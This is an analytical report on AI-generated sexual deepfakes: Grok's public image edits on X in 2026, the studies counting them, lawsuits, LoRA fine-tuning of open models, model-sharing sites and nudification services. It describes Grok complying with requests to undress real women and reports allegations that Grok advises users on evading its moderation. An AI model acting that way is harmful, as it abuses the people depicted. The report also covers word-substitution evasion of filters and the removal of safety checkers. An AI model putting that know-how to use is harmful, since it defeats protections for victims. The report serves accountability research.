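Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on January 16. None of the blocks lasted much more than three weeks. The Philippines lifted its block after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia did so after X added safety measures.

### One reply instead of four steps

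*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how making and spreading a sexual fake of a real person used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, getting a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user only had to write a short request to Grok beneath a woman's photograph, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and anyone reading her posts could see it.

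People were already used to calling on Grok under other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. These figures cover all requests to Grok, including factual questions, but at least a quarter of the posts requested an image.

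Some women found the edited pictures in their own threads. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself and added that she had not given permission.

This arrangement also made moderation failures more harmful. When Grok failed to block a prohibited request on X, the company's own account published the image, whereas a private tool would have shown it only to the user who requested it, who could then choose whether to share it.

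### Counting the images of early January

The images were public, so outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with private tools. The most quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the case.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, with the help of an AI tool. That share of the total would be 3,002,712 images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

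CCDH defined sexualized images broadly. The definition covered photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A woman who asked Grok to improve a photo of herself in a swimsuit would have added to the count.

CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which it scaled up to 23,338. This estimate is much less precise because it depends on so few images. The random variation in a small count is roughly its square root, here about 10, and a 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction:

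101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121

Each sampled image stands for about 231 in the total, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives 2.95 to 3.05 million. Neither range allows for mistakes by the AI tool or the difficulty of judging age from a picture.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the estimate for children when it refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and it counted pictures of children in swimwear, which may not all legally be CSAM. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X, and even after X removed a post, the picture stayed available at its own web address.

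CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs. It therefore could not tell which images were edits of real photographs, which originals were already sexualised, or who had consented, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, nevertheless called Grok "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material", quoted in The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026). Many of the three million images were probably abusive, but CCDH could not determine how many from its data.

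Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. The journalists used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual in 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, from which they estimated a total of 1.8 million among the 4.4 million images posted over nine days. This roughly agrees with CCDH's figure for women, which was almost two million over eleven days. Most of the gap between 1.8 million and CCDH's total of 3 million seems to come from CCDH's inclusion of men.

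Bouchaud looked at a slightly earlier period, 25 December to 1 January, which includes four days before the new feature. His 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people as appearing to be women. A manual check of 100 images supported these proportions. The model estimated an apparent age of 18 or under in 2% of all images, and most of those were not sexualised. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

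All three counts leave out images that people made in private. WIRED reported in January that Grok's app and website produced far more graphic material than what appeared on X. AI Forensics had recovered about 800 items from the app and website and judged almost 10% to be sexual imagery of people who looked very young. Nobody knows how typical those items were, since people had shared or saved them in ways that let researchers find them.

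### What was left in February and March

The most careful measurement began after X introduced its restrictions. Fontana and colleagues used ten research accounts to load Grok's public replies page at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image generated by Grok, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

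An AI model then compared each request with the images before and after the edit. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. One of the researchers reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. Counting every flagged conversation would have given a rate of 5.3%, which is a reason to be cautious about counts that rely mostly on automated labels.

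The true rate could also be higher than 3.05%. To test the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had passed as harmless. The model did well, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that it probably missed few cases. But 100 conversations is a small sample of the roughly 47,400 that it passed. If one in every 100 of those was wrongly passed, the model missed about 470 cases, which would raise the rate to 4%. The researchers also sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

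The abuse was spread over time. The rate was in the low single digits on most days and peaked at slightly above 6%. Users typically asked for gradual changes to the clothing, pose or body of the person in a photograph, and three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change.

#### Who asked

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who requested an image. Of these users, 669 appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth, or some 34 cases each. These figures probably understate the role of repeat requesters, because the sample includes only some of each person's requests.

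This concentration should make enforcement easier. By then only subscribers could make images through Grok's account, so most of these people were presumably paying customers whose payment details X had. But even if X had removed all 170 repeat users after their first case, those 170 first cases and the 669 from people who appeared once would have remained, which is more than half of the total.

#### Who appeared in the images

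About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the people depicted presented as women. The AI model that assigned these labels was right about the number of people 96% of the time and about gender presentation 99.5% of the time.

The model also sorted people by public role:

| Role | Share of people depicted |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
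| Other | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

These labels are much less reliable. When Fontana and colleagues checked 200 of them, only 52% were correct, and two human reviewers often disagreed. Most errors involved private individuals, content creators and the "other" group. It is hard to tell from a profile whether a woman with a few thousand followers is a content creator or a private person who posts a lot. The researchers regard 22.7% as a conservative figure for private individuals because some people in the other groups may be private too. But the model may also have labelled some creators as private, so the figure could be too high or too low. The labels do support the more modest conclusion that many of the targets were not famous.

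#### Whether they consented

The researchers could not verify who was making a request or whether the person in the picture had agreed to it, so they relied on the grammar of the request. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person depicted, and in 1,469 the user referred to somebody else. Without the 57, the rate is 2.94%. Most of the 1,469 were probably non-consensual, but a user can have permission to edit a partner's photograph, and a user who writes "me" may be posing as the victim.

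The team had asked X for data in late 2025 under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but X refused. The researchers acknowledge that the way they collected their data probably broke X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and that the problem of sexual fakes on X goes much further than Grok.

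### Why 65% did not fall to 3%

The measurements do not show that X's restrictions cut the share of abusive images from 65% to 3%, because the two figures count different things.

| | Period | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Any photorealistic person in a sexual situation, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexual images of women | At least 41% |
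| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | A user requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | 3.05% |

CCDH would have counted both a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit and a bikini photograph whose colours a user asked Grok to brighten. Fontana and colleagues would have excluded the first because no real person appears in it, and the second because the user requested nothing sexual. Applying their narrower definition to the January images would give a share well below 65%, but nobody has done so. The later study also counted conversations instead of single images, and covered a smaller group of users, most of them probably subscribers.

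The restrictions clearly had some effect. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly once X limited the feature to subscribers. But Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they say they cannot tell whether the share of images that were abusive rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Circumvention or a missing guardrail?

In November 2026, after two American states sued, the company answered with a long statement on X. It said people had tried to make sexual images of minors by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections and that offenders should face prosecution. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contrasts the statement's serious tone with Musk's early jokes about the images.

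Some users evaded Grok's safeguards. An audit by the researcher D. Lefkowitz examined 43 incidents of targeted sexualisation and found that users had replaced words that the safeguards might catch. Grok typically refused requests for nudes but carried out edits that put people in revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

That limit is the main weakness in the company's account. Most of the pictures that alarmed people in January showed women in bikinis and underwear, and users got them by asking in plain words. These requests were not jailbreaks, because Grok would not normally have refused them. The company's statement concerns explicit images of minors and real people, so it does not explain the millions of less explicit ones. Musk made a similarly narrow claim on 14 January, when he said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. CCDH estimated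 the number of sexualised images of children, which need not show nudity.

The speed of the fix also suggests that a guardrail had been missing. Soon after 14 January Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis, so xAI could evidently build such a check within about two weeks of the launch, and could probably have had one ready beforehand. It is debatable whether two weeks was prompt, since Grok posted more than four million images before the first restriction took effect. Bouchaud inferred that Grok filtered requests weakly because it produced extremist propaganda when users openly asked for it.

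Critics say the gap was deliberate. In a January letter, 35 attorneys general told xAI that it had designed some of this behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", and pointed to the "spicy" mode, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They conceded that other AI platforms had similar problems and that malicious users shared the blame. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. X did benefit from the attention. On 6 January its head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. That benefit shows a motive, but proving that executives foresaw the abuse and chose to allow it would take internal documents or testimony.

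The cases from February and March are harder to classify because X by then had a rule against such edits on the site. Each confirmed case either got past a safeguard or fell outside what it covered, and Fontana and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Users circumvented a guardrail if they disguised a request, but not if they asked for a leotard and received it.

The company says users should face prosecution, but that also depends on the quality of its reports to the authorities. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than 90% of xAI's CSAM reports lacked information the center needed to use them.

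### Investigations and lawsuits

Outside the United States, most of the official action concerns privacy, data protection or the duties of online platforms.

| Place | Action |
|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission opened a formal investigation in January under the Digital Services Act |
| United Kingdom | The media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the data protection regulator on 3 February |
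| France | Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February in a wider criminal investigation; Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April |
| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February; by 3 March police had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half involving CSAM |
| Canada | The Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated privacy law |

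In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. He then ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The 35 attorneys general asked, among other things, that every X user be able to decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. This would remove the need to guess whether the person who posted a photograph had consented, but it would not protect someone whose picture another person had posted.

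Baltimore, the largest city to sue, filed its case on 24 March, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It sued under its consumer protection ordinance and objects to the marketing of Grok as a general-purpose assistant (City of Baltimore, 2026). Oregon and Virginia followed on 23 November with separate but coordinated cases, also under consumer protection law. Stanciuc (2026) calls them the first state lawsuits against SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X and xAI.

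Consumer protection law works well for these plaintiffs because it covers the company's own conduct, namely how it designed Grok and what it told the public about Grok's safety. The states are seeking court orders against the alleged practices, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). They also allege that Grok can still make such images and advises users on getting past its moderation. In their complaints, they repeat CCDH's figure of three million images but give the period as eight days instead of eleven. SpaceX's representatives did not respond to a request for comment, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), though the company posted its statement on X.

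People who say they were victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York on 15 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over CSAM that they say a Grok user made from pictures of them. In June, the British MP Jess Asato brought a claim for misuse of private information, and in November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh sued over the removal of her hijab.

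For many victims, suing under their own name would draw more attention to the images. In July a federal judge in California let a group of women proceed under pseudonyms and found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The plaintiff in a proposed class action alleges, but has yet to prove, that xAI used abusive outputs to train Grok further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

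xAI has meanwhile gone to court to place responsibility on users. Its July lawsuit against a man whom it accuses of making CSAM with Grok was its first against a user, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The two positions are not strictly incompatible. A court could find that a user broke the law and that the company should have made it harder for him to do so.

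The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. The EU has already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but that fine predates the Grok investigation and concerned other matters, such as X's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court, and in September the US Justice Department moved to support the challenge. Vergnolle considers the Grok investigation a critical test of the law, because failure to enforce it over CSAM would bode badly for enforcement against more contested kinds of harmful content. In the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, she also asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has.

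## How are open image and video models adapted to make prohibited content?

xAI could change what Grok would draw within about two weeks because Grok runs on xAI's own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't do the same, because any check on requests or outputs is then up to the user. The developer also doesn't know who has a copy and cannot recall the file, so a licence that forbids sexual images of real people has little force. The parameters still limit what the model can draw, but users can change those too.

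### How fine-tuning adds a subject, a style or a face

Fine-tuning can teach a model to draw what its training data left out, such as nudity or the face of a particular woman. It adjusts the model's parameters until the model can reproduce what a small set of new pictures has in common, which may be a painter's style or one person's face. The model can then place that face in scenes that none of the pictures showed.

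Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of computing power, and adapters are a way around that. LoRA stands for "low-rank adaptation". Much of an image model consists of large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it, made by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they hold 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. A correction this small can't represent every possible change to the model, but it is enough for a face or a style. The result is a small file that works only when someone attaches it to the base model.

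Training an adapter to depict a particular person takes few pictures and only a consumer-grade computer. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found adapters whose makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, which is fewer than many people have posted of themselves.

Fine-tuning produces a lasting change that anyone can copy, and no provider can see or stop its use on a private computer. Once someone has trained an adapter, others can download and use it without knowing how to train one. By contrast, a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, and the provider can see the attempt, suspend the account and patch the weakness.

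An adapter for a real person's likeness can be used to make sexual images even if its maker trained it only on red-carpet photographs, because the ability to draw nudity can come from the base model. That makes it hard for a site to judge an adapter by its sample pictures.

### What people advertise on model-sharing sites

People publish adapters and altered models on model-sharing sites such as Civitai, which specialises in image and video models, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. In the broadest count of those meant for prohibited uses, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 on eight sites, published between October 2022 and May 2026. About 95% were adapters and the rest were complete models.

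The researchers read the rules of seven of the eight sites (the other publishes none) and treated as harmful anything that at least one site prohibits or restricts. They drew 99 search words from those rules, entered them into the sites' search engines, and kept the 28,948 results that were text-to-image models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each model's title, tags, description and sample images and assigned it to any of 17 types of harmful use that clearly applied. At least one type applied to 83% of the models, but this is not the share of harmful models on the sites, because the search words were chosen to find prohibited or restricted content.

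| Advertised use | Models |
|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 |
| Explicit body parts, fluids or fetishes | 9,623 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 9,065 |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 |
| Sexual content about minors | 1,105 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 |
| Cruel violence and abuse | 731 |
| Spam and deception | 58 |
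| Political misinformation | 20 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 1 |

The table lists the largest types and those closest to deception and hate. Its rows add up to more than the total because 14,921 models fall under more than one type. Together, the five sexual types cover 75.74% of all the models.

Much of that sexual content is legal. Only three of the seven sites restrict sexualised poses, the largest type, so a model can count as harmful here even if its host site allows it. Fewer than a third of all the models are for realistic sexual content or real people's likenesses, and 7,917 are built on the most common family of base models, which is for drawn illustrations. A large part of the total therefore probably concerns invented characters. However, the output of the 1,105 models for sexual content about minors may well be CSAM.

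Two people checked a sample of 500 models and found that about 12% of the harmful labels were wrong. For example, GPT-5 labeled one model as political misinformation because its description warned users against political manipulation. That error rate could badly distort a count of 20, though it hardly affects a count of 17,499.

Open models could still be used to make political and hateful content even if the low counts for both are right. A general model can already draw politicians, crowds and flags, so a propagandist has little need for a special adapter. All seven sites also prohibit hateful material, which gives uploaders a good reason not to advertise it. The counts cover only advertised purposes, and people can use a model with a harmless description to make hateful pictures.

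Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models and 18 of their base models on 34 harmful prompts. An AI judge rated the images from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the adapted models averaged 3.42, against 3.07 for the base models. The average rose to 3.49 when the researchers added the words that a model's maker had linked to its new subject. This modest gain suggests that the base models could already produce much of this material. But the average covers many kinds of harm, and the gains may be larger for some of them. It also doesn't measure how well an adapted model reproduces a particular person's face.

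Some makers use their models to sell services. One group of 668 linked listings, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, directed customers to a price list for new adapters and a record of 914 completed commissions. Another group of 40 listings used pornographic and deepfake models to advertise a service for creating social media accounts in bulk.

### Why one study found 34,000 likenesses and another 935

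The figure of 935 models for real people's likenesses looks very low compared with the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by uploaders that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai by December 2024. Those models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Hawkins and colleagues found another 197 in a narrower search of Hugging Face, for a total of 34,636, which fits their headline figure of almost 35,000.

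Hawkins and colleagues labelled more than 15,000 variants of two popular model families by hand. Of the 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96% depicted women. Some of the people were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. All the "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 users, one of whom had posted 975. The Flux family of image models, released in August 2024, seems to have sped up the creation of such variants. By December, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

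It is unknown how many of these models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but they had reason to be discreet because Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in a suggestive context. The rules did not clearly prohibit a *model* of a real person, so an uploader could comply by posting innocent sample pictures. The researchers generated no images for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check what the models would produce.

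Hawkins and colleagues counted every model with the tag, while Wang and colleagues counted only those that turned up in a search for prohibited uses and that GPT-5 classed as likenesses with high confidence. An adapter named after an actress, with a bland description, would be in the first count but could easily be missing from the second. GPT-5 also missed some names that uploaders had disguised. Civitai banned such models between the two studies, but the fall from 34,439 to 935 can't be used to measure the ban's effect because the studies counted different things.

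### Civitai's bans and the copies

Payment companies strongly influenced Civitai's change of policy. In April 2025 the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to pause card payments from 23 May. That month Civitai also banned all models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, also under pressure from payment processors,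 according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded models before Civitai removed them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. When a journalist sent the company links to some offending models, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

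Wang and colleagues measured the copying on a larger scale and found that 9,760 of their 23,947 models (40.76%) were mirrored from another site. Most of these came from one archive, which collects models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules. All 8,318 of its listings count as mirrored. On the other seven sites, the share is 9% (1,442 of 15,629). The number of distinct models is well below 23,947 because the researchers counted each version and each copy separately.

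The archive listed 997 models that Civitai had removed. They made up 11.99% of its listings, which is the study's figure for models still available after a ban, and about 4% of all the models in the study. Neither percentage is the chance that a banned model stays available, because calculating that would also require counting the models that disappeared completely.

Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and a mass upload of its models to the archive followed the next day. But the number of new models for prohibited uses on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

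A ban can still make a model harder to find when copies survive, because users have to know that the archive exists, and its copies don't appear beside ordinary models in Civitai's search results. The copying also depends on few people. The archive stores many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could review those accounts much more easily than it could inspect every model it hosts.

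Checking the models is harder than finding the accounts. A site that suspects a model was trained on CSAM can't test it by generating images, because the images could be illegal. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining a model's parameters and internal workings instead, but leaves controlled experiments to future work. Proactive checks can catch at least the more obvious cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and they found no models on the site designed for photorealistic depictions of minors.

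### Open models that run in a browser

Many newer models can edit a photograph directly, so users can alter a picture of someone without an adapter for that person's face. They don't need a powerful computer either, because Hugging Face hosts tools, called Spaces, that run such models in a web browser. The non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026).

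To measure demand, AI Forensics set up its own Spaces, which it did not advertise as sexual. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% involved a minor. Visitors to a few experimental tools may differ from Hugging Face's users in general, but the figures suggest that this use is not rare.

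Because Hugging Face hosts these tools, somebody other than the user could check the requests and results. But AI Forensics found signs of output moderation in only 3% of the nearly 500 Spaces it reviewed, and no moderation of prompts or uploaded images in any of them. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some makers of these tools adopt, but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

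AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Testing each tool is a much smaller job than scanning everything the tools produce, so the prototype doesn't refute the company's claim. But it may make the claim less important, because Hugging Face could test image-editing tools before listing them and require a filter on any that fail.

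Wang and colleagues compared five safety mechanisms by running 34 harmful prompts through each of six adapted models. Stable Diffusion's original safety checker flagged 17% of the attempts, while the best of the newer methods flagged 96%. All the prompts were harmful, so the test did not measure how often the better filters would block harmless ones. Makers of adapted models seldom include even the original checker. Of the 1,141 complete models in the study, 45 came with it, and eight of those included instructions for disabling it.

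Hugging Face faces the same question over altered text models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 text models with their guardrails removed.

### Video models and their developers' choices

Video generators appear to be following the path image generators took a few years earlier. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that developers' decisions about training data and release largely determine which models people misuse. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the previous month, and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each family's share of the adult results by its share of the other results, so a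 ratio above 1 means the family is over-represented in adult content.

Alibaba's Wan 2 was the clearest case of a model family used disproportionately for adult content. It accounted for 40% of the adult results on Reddit and 16% of the rest, a ratio of 2.5. Its ratio was 1.5 for models on Civitai and the archive, and 1.04 for videos on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues name three other families as disproportionately used for adult content, but the evidence for those is mixed, since each had a ratio above 1 on one measure and below 1 on at least one other. For comparison, Grok Imagine had a ratio of 0.58 on Reddit, though the researchers collected that figure in November 2025, before the surge in people using Grok to undress women on X.

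Search results are a rough measure. A single popular thread can mention several models, and most adult videos may well show invented people. The researchers assume that a model's popularity for adult content indicates its popularity for non-consensual imagery. This is plausible because both require the same abilities, but the researchers could not test it directly.

Their best evidence that training data matters comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion image models:

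| Generation | Adult content in training data | Adult models on Civitai | Adult models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of adult models fell by 99.5% after filtering, but dividing the counts by the ratios of adult to other models shows that other models fell almost as steeply, from about 75,700 to about 930. Hardly anyone adapted version 2 for any purpose. Complaints on Reddit show that filtering caused some of its unpopularity, but users also found it poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The ratio is therefore a fairer measure of filtering's effect, and it fell by more than half. The researchers infer that Stability AI resumed training on adult content for SDXL, partly from how much people used the model to make it, so SDXL is weak evidence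 of a link between such training and such use.

Filtering a model's training data doesn't guarantee that people can't adapt it to make sexual content either. Alibaba reported that it had filtered all of Wan's training data for adult content, but Wan still became the favourite. The filter may have been weak, or fine-tuning may have restored what it removed. Outsiders can't tell which, because Alibaba has published no details and did not reply to the researchers' questions.

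The other developers disclosed little more. None of the ten reported training a model to forget sexual content, releasing it in stages, or testing what it could do after fine-tuning. Five mentioned non-consensual imagery in their licences. Kamachee and colleagues looked only at documents in English, although several of the developers are Chinese. The lack of testing after fine-tuning is the most serious omission, because most of the misuse involves adapted versions. A developer who tests only the original model learns little about what people will do with it.

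### Should developers keep releasing open models?

Open release has benefits. Researchers can examine a model's parameters directly, which they need to do to study its biases or develop better safeguards. People can use a private photograph or an unpublished manuscript without sending it to a company. Small firms can build products without depending on a few large providers, any of which could raise prices or withdraw access. Open models also keep a few companies from deciding, in effect, what people can generate. For example, artists can use them to make lawful adult work that companies such as Google prohibit.

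Kamachee and colleagues do not want to ban open models and consider powerful ones probably inevitable. They ask developers to filter training data, make it harder to restore a model's ability to produce sexual content, test models after fine-tuning and release them gradually. One experimental method they cite let a model resist up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images but still learn from harmless ones. A patient person could train the model for longer, but many would give up.

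Filtering out a model's ability to draw people who have not consented also removes its ability to draw consenting adults, because the two tasks require nearly the same abilities. Artists would be among those affected. Gradual release is also harder for a university group than for Alibaba.

Such safeguards may still prevent some misuse, although a common objection is that they come too late because capable models without them are already on thousands of computers. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where research has found that removing pirated copies from search results raises legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users can still find them. They add that many people who make non-consensual images are teenagers with little skill, whom a small obstacle may well deter. The comparison with piracy is weaker for existing models, because a pirate has to search again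 for every film, while one download of a model can produce any number of images. It fits new models better, because each generation produces more convincing results and people who want the best quality have to keep looking for the latest one.

Research, privacy and competition may justify openly releasing a general image model, but they hardly justify publishing an adapter whose only purpose is to reproduce one woman's face without her permission. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting an adapter for a particular person. A site would have to check each adapter only once, unlike a company filtering millions of requests, and the uploader already knows who is in the training pictures.

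## How do nudification services and forums supply fake sexual images?

Setting up an open model takes some patience and, for video, a powerful computer. Someone who wants a fake nude can avoid both by uploading a photograph to a nudification service or posting it on a forum and asking a stranger to make the image.

### What a nudification service sells

A customer of a nudification service uploads one photograph of a clothed person, chooses options from a menu and receives a sexual picture of that person. The service supplies the model, the computer and the prompt, so the customer needs no technical skill.

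Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, went through 20 nudification websites in July 2024 as a new customer would. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give such sites pictures of real people, so they could report what the sites advertised but not how well it worked.

Eighteen of the 20 offered automatic undressing. Of the other two, one swapped faces into sexual pictures and one passed photographs to people who used AI tools to make the nudes, for $20 each. Nine sites also offered to show the person in a sexual act. By mid-2025 a growing number of services could turn one photograph into a short explicit video, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. (Indicator is a publication that investigates deception online.)

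Customers usually buy credits, or a subscription that includes a certain number of images. At each site's cheapest paid level, an image cost $0.31 on average, and prices ranged from $0.06 to $1. Eight sites made the first nude image for free but blurred or watermarked it to get the customer to pay for a clean copy.

Nearly all of this business involves pictures of women. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 19 specialised in them. Williams (2025), in *There Are No Limits!*, studied 29 apps and found that all could undress women but only 12 could undress men. The other 17 put a female body on a man's photograph, according to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*. This is probably because the models were trained mostly on pictures of women. One app labelled its feature for undressing men the "gay section", which suggests that its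 makers assumed every customer was male.

Williams started with 101 candidates and excluded, among others, apps that did not require users and the people pictured to be adults. The remaining 29 therefore probably have stricter stated rules than the rest of the market.

### How the services differ from mainstream products

| | Mainstream image generators | Nudification services |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pictures of all kinds, under rules against sexual images of real people without consent | Sexual images of real people |
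| Consent | Filters block many requests, but can rarely establish consent | Ten of 20 sites mentioned it in their terms, and none verified it |
| Age of the person pictured | Rules, filters and reports to the authorities | Seven of 20 sites required an adult, and only in their terms |
| Cost | Often free, or part of a general subscription | Typically well under a dollar an image |
| Traceability | Account monitoring and, at some companies, invisible watermarks | Mostly cryptocurrency; four of 20 sites let users start without logging in |

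The figures for nudification services come from Gibson and colleagues. Seven of the sites they studied put a visible watermark on images but sold its removal as part of their most expensive subscription.

A nudification service, unlike a general image generator, handles only one kind of request, so it could ask for proof of consent each time. Gibson and colleagues point out that some pornography sites already check performers' identity documents and compare their faces with the uploaded content. Half of the nudification sites instead relied on a line about consent in their terms, which mainly helps the company by letting it blame the customer if someone complains.

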